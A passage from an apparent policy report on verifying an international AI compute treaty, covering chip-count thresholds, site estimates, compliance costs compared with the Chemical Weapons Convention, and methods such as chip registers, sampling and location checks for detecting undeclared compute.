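The limits for small buyers range from 16 chips to 2,500, mostly because they are meant to prevent the training of different models. MIRI wants to stop anyone from training a model close to those of 2025, whereas American officials were trying to keep certain buyers from matching the newest ones. Negotiators would need to agree on which training runs to forbid before they could choose between these limits.

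None of these limits treats commercial use exactly as the Convention does. The Convention keeps phosgene on its lightest schedule however many tonnes a plant makes. In the diffusion rule and the March draft, commercial use justified an exemption for small quantities, and a buyer lost the exemption as its orders grew. An exemption that depends on quantity suits AI compute better, because larger clusters are more dangerous.

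Export rules also don't cover the country with the most chips, because a buyer in the United States needs no export licence for a domestic order of any size. An American company could buy 500,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Texas, and none of the export limits in the table would apply. Other governments would be unlikely to accept a treaty with the same gap, so American companies would have to accept limits at home like those Washington has so far designed for foreign buyers.

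## How many operators would each line catch, and at what cost?

A line at 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably catch fewer than 100 sites worldwide, while a line at 16 would catch tens of thousands. Nobody has a full list of the world's AI clusters, so these are estimates, and they get rougher as the line gets lower.

### Counting the large sites

Epoch AI keeps the best public count of AI data centres. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimate each site's computing power from disclosed chip numbers or from the cooling equipment visible outside. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 99 sites. The five largest together held about 4.85 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 alone held almost 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the dataset's coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December, with a 90%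 confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, mostly in the United States, so the sites it misses are not a random sample. It acknowledges missing many below 100 megawatts. At the five largest sites, 100 megawatts supports about 110,000 H100-equivalents, so the data start to become less complete near the highest of the four lines.

Chinese sites are especially scarce. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of an earlier version of the dataset, notes that only three of its 86 sites were Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), some of them rented from abroad.

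Epoch AI also published a site-by-site list in June 2026. Leaving out projections and unfinished sites, it gives this tally:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Operating sites | Combined H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 25 | 6.8 million |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 14 | 0.9 million |

There are far fewer operators than sites. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 19 of the 25 largest sites. SpaceXAI owned two, and Alibaba, CoreWeave and Fluidstack owned one each. The last site, in Malaysia, has no named owner on the list. Lowering the line to 10,000 would have added 14 sites but only one new named owner, the cloud company Nscale, and up to three unnamed ones.

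### Estimating the rest

Below 10,000, any estimate requires assumptions about how the remaining chips are spread out. The author's estimate below starts from a world total of about 40 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2026. That total is Epoch AI's figure of 16 million for the end of 2025, multiplied by the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales.

The 25 largest sites in the June list averaged about 270,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that sites between 10,000 and 100,000 average a tenth of that, those between 1,000 and 10,000 a hundredth, and so on down. It includes three cases for how the world's compute is divided among these size bands. In the middle case, sites above 100,000 hold half of all compute, and each lower band holds half as much as the one above it. In the concentrated case, the top band holds 70%, and each lower band holds 30% as much as the one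 above it. In the spread-out case, the top band holds 30%, and each lower band holds 70% as much as the one above it. The range of 30% to 70% for the top band roughly matches Epoch AI's confidence interval.

| Line in H100-equivalents | Concentrated | Middle | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 sites, 70% of compute | 75 sites, 50% | 45 sites, 30% |
| 10,000 | 410 sites, 91% | 440 sites, 75% | 360 sites, 51% |
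| 1,000 | 1,300 sites, 97% | 2,300 sites, 88% | 2,500 sites, 66% |
| 16 | 10,000 sites, over 99% | 42,000 sites, 96% | 84,000 sites, 82% |

The method makes the three site counts for the 10,000 line come out close together, so the true number is less certain than the narrow range implies. If the largest sites now average 400,000 rather than 270,000, every count in the table falls by about a third. The 82% in the bottom row is probably too low, since a single server with eight current Nvidia chips exceeds the 16-chip line.

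An older dataset offers a rough check on the 1,000 line. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a list of 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that it covered 10–20% of the world's cluster computing power in early 2025. For systems built after 2024, the entry requirement was 1,000 H100-equivalents. Scaling up from that share gives 2,500 to 5,000 clusters in all, but the true number for early 2025 was probably lower, because the list includes older systems well below today's line and counts a cluster again after a major upgrade.

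The gaps in that dataset are another reason scaling is risky. It covered 43% of the computing power at Meta, 10% at Amazon's cloud division and none at Apple. Epoch AI has since replaced it with the satellite-based count.

### When raising the line stops being cheap

If a few sites hold most of the compute, a treaty can exempt almost every site and still cover most of the chips. In the middle case, raising the line from 16 to 1,000 exempts about 39,000 sites and loses coverage of 9% of the world's compute. Raising it to 10,000 exempts about 1,900 more sites and loses another 12.5%, and raising it to 100,000 exempts only about 370 more and loses another 25%. For each percentage point of coverage lost, the first step exempts more than 4,000 sites, the second about 150 and the third about 15.

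This works only while the number of sites rises less than tenfold for each tenfold drop in size. It rises fivefold in the middle case and sevenfold in the spread-out case. If it rose tenfold, small sites would together hold as much compute as large ones, and each step up would lose as much coverage as the one before. The spread-out case stays below that limit, but its first step up still gives up about 16% of the world's compute, which is a lot to leave unwatched.

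Besides the share of world compute covered, it matters how quickly an exempt site could complete a large training run. At 50% utilisation, a site just below 1,000 H100-equivalents needs more than seven months for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, while one just above 10,000 needs about 23 days. If a treaty banned such runs, raising the line from 16 to 1,000 would exempt mostly sites that could break the ban only very slowly, whereas raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 would exempt about 370 sites that could each break it within a month.

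Limited inspection capacity, however, favors a higher line. In the middle case, an AI inspectorate that made 200 visits a year, as the OPCW does for industry, could visit each site above 100,000 chips between two and three times a year. It could visit each site above 10,000 chips about every two years and each site above 1,000 about every 11 years. At the 16-chip line, the average gap between visits to a site would be roughly 200 years.

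All of these counts will grow. In September 2024, Epoch AI's list had one site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and by June 2026 it had 25. If every site grew 2.5-fold in a year, the number above any fixed line would nearly double in the middle case.

### What chemical companies spend

The paperwork for chemical declarations is a small burden even for a small company. The Bureau of Industry and Security has estimated that it takes about 12 hours for a Schedule 2 declaration, 2.5 hours for a Schedule 3 declaration, and five hours for one covering unlisted organic chemicals.

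Hosting inspectors takes longer, but it happens rarely. Suppose, as a guess, that a company needs two staff-days for every inspector-day, including preparation. A Schedule 3 visit of 10 inspector-days would then take about 160 hours of staff time, but at one visit every 37 years that averages four hours a year. A Schedule 2 site, with a visit of 18 inspector-days every five and a half years, would average about 52 hours a year. Adding the forms brings the totals to about 7 hours a year for Schedule 3 and 64 for Schedule 2. Most of the time a company saves by being on the lighter list comes from the infrequent visits, not from the shorter form.

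Some of the burden falls on companies with little or nothing to report. The UK authority contacts roughly 350 organisations each year, and each has to work out whether the rules apply to it. A 16-chip line would create much more of this work, because thousands of firms and university departments own a server or two and would need to count their chips.

### The American estimate for AI

The closest official counterpart for AI is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists two triggers for reporting. The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the second was a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations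 per second with links of at least 300 gigabits per second. That cluster equals about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's site counts use, or 100,000 at the precision used for the training times above.

Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of their plans for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions and seven days to answer any follow-up.

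The bureau expected this reporting to take an estimated 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, according to a response from the technology trade group CCIA (2024). That is about 333 hours a year per company, or 83 per quarter. The yearly figure is roughly 130 times the estimate for a Schedule 3 declaration and 28 times the estimate for a Schedule 2 declaration. At an assumed $100 an hour, each company would have spent about $33,000 a year on reporting. At $25,000 per H100, the chips in a cluster at the reporting line would have cost over $1 billion.

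CCIA nevertheless called quarterly reporting too heavy and asked for one or two reports a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Its complaint is hard to take seriously on cost, but it is stronger on the government's workload, which CCIA also raised. Fifteen companies would send 60 reports a year. If every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents reported quarterly, the government would have to read and question about 1,760 reports a year in the middle case.

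The figure of 5,000 hours was a forecast, and the executive order behind the proposal is no longer in force. The figure also covers only reporting, so it is little help in estimating a company's burden under other rules. The main burden of the diffusion rule was the risk of not getting a licence. If a rule made cloud companies check their customers' identities, the work would grow with the number of customers instead of the number of chips.

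### Who would pay

Paperwork is only one kind of burden, and the company that fills in the forms may not be the one that loses most.

| Burden | Who bears most of it | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Data-centre owners | Frequent reports and low thresholds |
| Downtime | Data-centre owners, and tenants whose jobs stop | Inspections that take machines out of service |
| Exposure of secrets | AI developers and other cloud customers | Questions about what the chips are doing |
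| Delay and lost sales | Chipmakers and their buyers | Having to wait for permission |

Shutting down chips for inspection could cost an operator far more than paperwork. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost around $3.5 billion. If the owner writes that off over five years, each day costs about $1.9 million, whether or not the chips are working. Stopping the whole site for one day would cost more than 50 times the annual paperwork in the American estimate. Taking 1% of the machines out of service for a day would cost about $19,000, and reading serial numbers while the chips run should cost almost nothing. How a treaty's inspections are done therefore matters more to a large operator than how long the declaration is.

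A reporting duty on site owners would mainly put their tenants' information at risk. When a developer such as OpenAI rents its chips, the landlord would handle the paperwork, but the reports could reveal the developer's research plans. Some landlords also compete with their tenants. SpaceX, which trains its own models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. If the treaty required site owners to describe each large job, SpaceX would have to collect details of its competitors' work. Letting tenants report directly to the inspectorate would avoid this, but it would also bring more companies into the system.

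Delay depends on whether the rule requires notice or permission. An owner can give notice during construction without delaying the project. But if the owner must wait two weeks for approval after the chips arrive, a 100,000-chip site loses about $27 million by the same calculation. Chipmakers suffer most when permission might be refused, because they would lose the sale. A treaty that only required owners to declare what they had bought would largely spare them.

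Universities and startups mostly rent compute or own very small clusters, so a high line would affect them only indirectly, through prices and records of their use. Europe is a partial exception, because the EU plans 19 public "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each to serve small firms, researchers and startups (Sieker 2025, *Built for Purpose?*). A line at 10,000 H100-equivalents could catch all of them, although together they would hold at most about 1% of the world's compute. The public bodies that run the factories could easily declare their chips, but the startups using them would have more reason to worry if inspectors also asked who was running what.

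### Does a light duty entrench the largest firms?

Opponents of regulation often argue that even modest duties help big companies, because a small firm must do much the same paperwork with fewer people. The table applies the American estimate of $33,000 a year to owners of different sizes. It values chips at about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the price used for recent Nvidia hardware in the earlier exercise.

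| H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips | Annual paperwork as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one server) | $300,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 | $15 million | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | $150 million | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | $1.5 billion | 0.002% |

The argument is right at the 16-chip line, because nobody would keep a $300,000 server if the forms cost 11% of its price every year. Small owners would sell their machines and rent from the cloud, and five companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute. The MIRI draft's rule on declared facilities would also push small owners to sell and rent. A form like the one for Schedule 3 would remove most of this problem, since it would take 2.5 hours a year and, at $100 an hour, cost the server's owner $250.

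Across all 42,000 sites in the middle case, the American form would take 14 million hours a year, the work of about 7,000 full-time employees. The chemical form would take 105,000 hours, or about 50 employees. A low line is practical only with a very short form, from which inspectors would learn little beyond who owns how many chips.

At 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, paperwork can't plausibly keep anyone out of the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already made this argument. According to another law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, the bureau described the 15 companies it expected to catch as "well-resourced technology companies" and reasoned that only firms with vast computing power could cross the thresholds. The June list of sites supports this. A duty that applied only above 100,000 H100-equivalents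 would fall mainly on the five biggest owners and would, if anything, slightly favour everyone else.

The reply is weaker against a rule that requires permission. Under a high line, a challenger needs permission just as it becomes big enough to compete, while the established companies already have their clusters running and know the officials. CoreWeave and Fluidstack each had one site above 100,000 in June. Google could handle a delay by moving work to another of its data centres, but either of these companies might lose a customer. Growth also makes it harder to promise that a high line will only ever affect giants, unless negotiators keep raising it.

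Developers who publish their models are another awkward case. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing models that perform well with less compute. A project that gives its model away may have no revenue to pay a compliance team, even if a sponsor has lent it a very large cluster. Requiring the project to report on its model would burden it, while requiring the cluster's owner to count and declare chips would barely affect it.

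## How could a lightly supervised tier still expose cheating?

An owner in a light tier files a short form and rarely meets an inspector, so most evidence of cheating has to come from other sources. The best ones to start with are the companies that make and sell the chips, because there are few of them.

### Counting chips at the factory

Declarations from producers alone, as under Schedule 3, would reveal more about accelerators than about chemicals, because each accelerator has a serial number. If a seller's list of chips doesn't match a buyer's, an official can see which chips are missing and who last had them. With a chemical such as triethanolamine, the OPCW can see only that two governments reported different tonnages.

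*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described such a register. Monitors would watch production lines at the factories that could make advanced chips, which then numbered fewer than two dozen. Each company that cut, packaged or shipped the chips would be responsible for any that disappeared while it held them. Once a chip reached its final owner, the register would link its serial number to that owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. Individuals who own a few chips could be exempt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that holding the last owner responsible gives every company in the chain a reason to prevent diversion.

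The basic check is whether the number of chips made equals the number at declared sites plus those in transit or storage, scrapped, or sold to exempt buyers. Inspectors would also have to confirm the number made. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose random visits to chip factories to check that no production line is making unregistered chips.

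In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked which methods would still work if small clusters became dangerous. They found that tracking new chips would still work well, because officials follow each chip from the factory regardless of the size of the cluster it ends up in, but that hidden sites get much harder to find as they shrink.

Today's records are far from complete. Using Epoch AI's estimates, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million H100-equivalents with a known owner, out of 20.2 million sold. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that officials could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one organisation gathered all of those in one place, it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under six hours at 50% utilisation. Even a register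 with an error of only 1% could miss about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the same run in 28 hours.

Missing chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners, so these figures describe the worst case. But they show that factory records alone can't rule out a violation. A register that begins at the factory also covers only new chips. Owners would have to declare the millions already sold, and inspectors would have to look for any that weren't declared.

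Resale is another weak point. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, while others go through server builders such as Dell or a handful of large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. The paper rates paperwork checks as low in effectiveness because sellers can forge documents. A treaty could require the large distributors to report every sale by serial number, but it would still depend on the small resellers to report where the chips went next.

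### The chance of a visit

Random inspections can test whether the register is accurate. If inspectors visit a share p of sites each year, a given site has a 1 − p chance of not being visited in any one year. The chance of at least one visit within n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to two inspection rates. The lower is the OPCW's rate for Schedule 3, ten visits a year among 374 sites. The higher is an assumed 200 visits a year among the 440 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier middle estimate.

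| Years | 2.7% of sites visited each year | 45% of sites visited each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 13% | 95% |
| 10 | 24% | 99.8% |

The higher rate is realistic for arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or over two per facility.

A visit can expose a violation only if it is still visible when the inspector arrives. A visit at any time could reveal missing chips, but a training run leaves every chip in its rack. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 23 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the evidence disappears when the run ends, the chance that a random visit falls within those 23 days is about 3% at the higher visit rate and 0.2% at the lower one.

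If the site had to keep reliable records for a year, the chance of a visit while the evidence existed would rise to about 45% at the higher rate. Keeping the records would improve the odds as much as making 16 times as many visits, and would probably cost far less.

The formula also assumes that a visit this year doesn't make one next year less likely. The OPCW lowers the score of recently inspected chemical plants, which spreads visits more fairly but gives their operators a good idea of when they are unlikely to be inspected. Baker recommends short notice and random timing. The 120 hours' notice given to Schedule 3 sites would leave an operator plenty of time to stop a program, even if it were too short to move thousands of servers.

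### Why 299 chips can be enough

Inspectors can check a site with 100,000 chips without counting them all, by drawing serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips. If 1% are missing, each draw has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is there, so the chance of finding nothing wrong in n draws is 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at 299 draws, which gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

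This is a standard method. The US meat inspection agency, FSIS, uses the same formula in its table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). The IAEA also plans its samples around the chance of finding at least one defective item, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. But it starts from the number of defects that would let somebody acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material, which matters more for security than a fixed percentage.

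The same approach makes chip sampling more demanding, because a percentage of chips that is harmless at a small site can amount to a large cluster in a national register.

| What is missing | Share | Random sample for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips from a site with 100,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 chips from the same site | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 chips from a register of 10 million | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

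Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. If the register were a year out of date, a sample of 299 would typically include one or two chips that had broken. Unless owners reported replacements promptly or kept the broken chips, a missing chip would be weak evidence of cheating.

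Inspectors also have to confirm that a chip is genuine. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro illegally shipped servers to China, then used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works, and suggest that a chip could prove its identity electronically.

They also describe a cheaper method, in which officials ask an owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours. They rate it highly effective, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It suits a light tier because no inspector enters the building, so the owner risks exposing fewer secrets. Repeated requests would be a nuisance for a firm with one server, but a random draw would rarely pick one of its chips.

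### Sampling for forbidden training

The same mathematics could expose a training run if the chips stored evidence of their computations. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The owner would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots against it.

Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s continues a run past a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and does another 10²⁵ FLOP over the following year. The extra computing would take only 314 chips at full speed, or 0.3% of the owner's chips. Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding at least one with a snapshot from past the limit, if each chip saved a snapshot about every ten days. Earlier snapshots would not help, because they would look like those from a lawful run.

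Extending this to the whole world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is fairly close to the estimated stock at the end of 2026. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

A lower limit requires more inspections. At 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft sets its ban, a forbidden run could use a tenth as many chips, so the inspectorate would need about 2,300 inspectors. The plan also depends on reliably telling true training records from false ones, a problem Shavit leaves to future research.

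### Checks from a distance

Remote checks could cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

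Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

A location check reveals little about the owner's business, so it is easier to accept than an inspection. But it shows only that a chip is roughly where it should be, not what it is doing, and it can't find a chip in a warehouse or one that is switched off. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret key could also fake its replies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that chips need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method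 against each other.

Confidential workload records could show how a site uses its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A secure computer could compare the certificates with the treaty's rules and tell inspectors only whether the site had passed. This would help inspectors detect violations with less risk of exposing secrets, but current chips are not secure enough for a rival state to trust. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

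Separate devices could monitor existing chips, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on the chips' own security. Sensors would measure the chips' power use, or devices on the network cables would record a sample of the traffic. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match and whether the declared work accounts for the total computing time. Small amounts of undeclared work could still fall within the margin of error.

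Another option is to limit what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Text questions and answers need little bandwidth, but the chips in a large training run must exchange far more data. A treaty could let a site that accepted these limits stay in a light tier even if it had many customers, and inspectors would not need to see its code. The limits would not prevent harmful uses of a finished model, and they would be less effective against training methods that need less communication.

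The table shows how ready each check is.

| Check | Readiness | Main difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little preparation needed | Staff may stay silent or lie | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
| Counting chips in person | Almost immediate | Needs access and many inspectors | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location from signal delay | About a year for export controls | Tampering by a determined state | Avellar and Grunewald |
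| Sensors for power and network traffic | One to three years | Making and installing them in large numbers | Scher and Thiergart |
| Certificates signed by chips | Limited versions exist | Chip security | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides could check. Ansari agrees that physical inspections are possible now but notes that they can't provide continuous monitoring. A light tier that began tomorrow could therefore count chips but would have to rely mostly on people to learn how operators used them.

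### Moving a site to a stricter tier

A site can outgrow the light tier, and sellers' reports can reveal this even if the owner says nothing. Suppose a company declares 900 H100-equivalents, and sellers later report delivering 4,000 more to the same address. The site can move to the middle tier as soon as the registered total passes the threshold, and the company then owes a fuller declaration.

The treaty should count purchases over any 12-month period, not by calendar year as the diffusion rule does. The total should also include sites that work together. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run. To stop sites from moving back and forth between tiers, the treaty could set the exit threshold somewhat below the entry threshold.

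Power use provides a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. A site that declared 1,000 but draws five megawatts is using about five times the expected power. It may have undeclared AI chips, or the extra power may be going to ordinary servers. The conversion needs regular updates because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

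Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose relying primarily on continuous monitoring, with inspections as backup. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others when the data looked unusual or a member state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. The researchers argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

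The Uppsala proposal draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This difference reflects what negotiators chose and doesn't measure which method caught more violations. The database also contains ten clauses that ban interfering with another state's satellites and other surveillance, and seven that ban concealment, all from bilateral treaties. An AI treaty with many members could include both kinds of ban.

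Automatic triggers would produce many false alarms. Suppose the network checks 2,300 sites every month and wrongly flags 1% of the readings. That makes 276 false alarms a year, more than the OPCW's annual programme of industry inspections. A trigger should therefore lead first to a written question with a deadline, and to an inspection only if no answer arrives in time or the answer doesn't fit the data. An inspection would still not require a government to make an accusation.

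### Keeping the tiers up to date

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fairly simple way to change its schedules. Under Article XV, any member can propose a change, the OPCW's Director-General evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. The recommendation stands unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the conference of all members decides. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of its approval. Members do not have to ratify it (OPCW Director-General, 2019).

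Members first used this procedure to add chemicals in 2019, when the treaty had been in force for 22 years. The additions included the Novichok nerve agents, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list*. Britain had accused Russia of using a Novichok in Salisbury in March 2018, which Russia denied. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reported that the conference approved the change without a vote. The approval came on 27 November 2019, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019). The OPCW (2020) also had to issue guidance on the new declarations and inspections.

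The process took 27 months from the attack to the new duties, even though no member blocked it. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall about eightfold at the slowest of the rates discussed earlier, and about 500-fold at 16-fold a year. The delay mattered less for chemicals because the general purpose criterion already made Novichok attacks illegal, a protection that an AI treaty might lack.

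One answer is to lower the thresholds automatically as algorithms improve. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, for example, could fall by a factor of 2.5 each year. Owners could plan for the change, and no state could block it. But the threshold would reach 1,000 after two and a half years and 16 after seven, and researchers don't agree that 2.5 is the right rate. The treaty would still fall behind if the true rate were much higher, while a lower one would mean that thousands of small firms faced needless duties.

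A falling threshold would also soon apply to sites that outsiders can't see. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually identify sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents from their large cooling equipment. They base this mainly on one study, whose software found every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 can fit in a shipping container. A deliberately hidden site could escape notice even with 10,000 or more.

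A technical committee could consider evidence that a formula leaves out, such as a new training method or a dangerous model that was trained with unusually little compute. It could also decide that a lower threshold could not be enforced. But governments with large AI industries would press their representatives to delay, and a committee that needs consensus may do nothing for years.

The best compromise is probably a default schedule that moves the threshold even if the committee fails to agree, but that the committee can change within set limits. Converting new chips into H100-equivalents can be fully automatic, because it depends on published specifications. Governments should still decide what to forbid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses doubt that any treaty could hold back a specific ability forever, and recommends using the delay to prepare defences.

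### The danger of false assurance

A light tier could be worse than none if governments treated a clean report as proof of compliance. They might relax their own intelligence work while a violator used undeclared chips. Avellar and Grunewald blame the IAEA's failure in Iraq partly on its heavy reliance on inspecting facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor only the compute owners choose to show them.

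A lightly supervised tier could expose cheating mainly by giving officials a record of what is normal, which would make unusual activity easier to recognise. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a central register would help officials spot patterns of diversion and inconsistencies between reports. Suppose a power company reports an unexplained load of ten megawatts. The source could be any of several hundred or more data centres of that size, or a factory or cryptocurrency mine. A register would let officials set aside the declared AI sites and ask about the rest.

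This reply is convincing for large sites and for chips that officials have tracked from the factory, but much weaker for older chips and small sites. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount. Ruling out the declared sites would still leave far too many to investigate.

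After the Gulf War, the IAEA began to combine inspections with a wider range of information about each country. An AI inspectorate would need to do the same, and to be precise about what its results mean. For example, if inspectors sample 299 chips from a site's register and find them all, they can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the registered chips are missing, but they have learned nothing about chips that were never registered.
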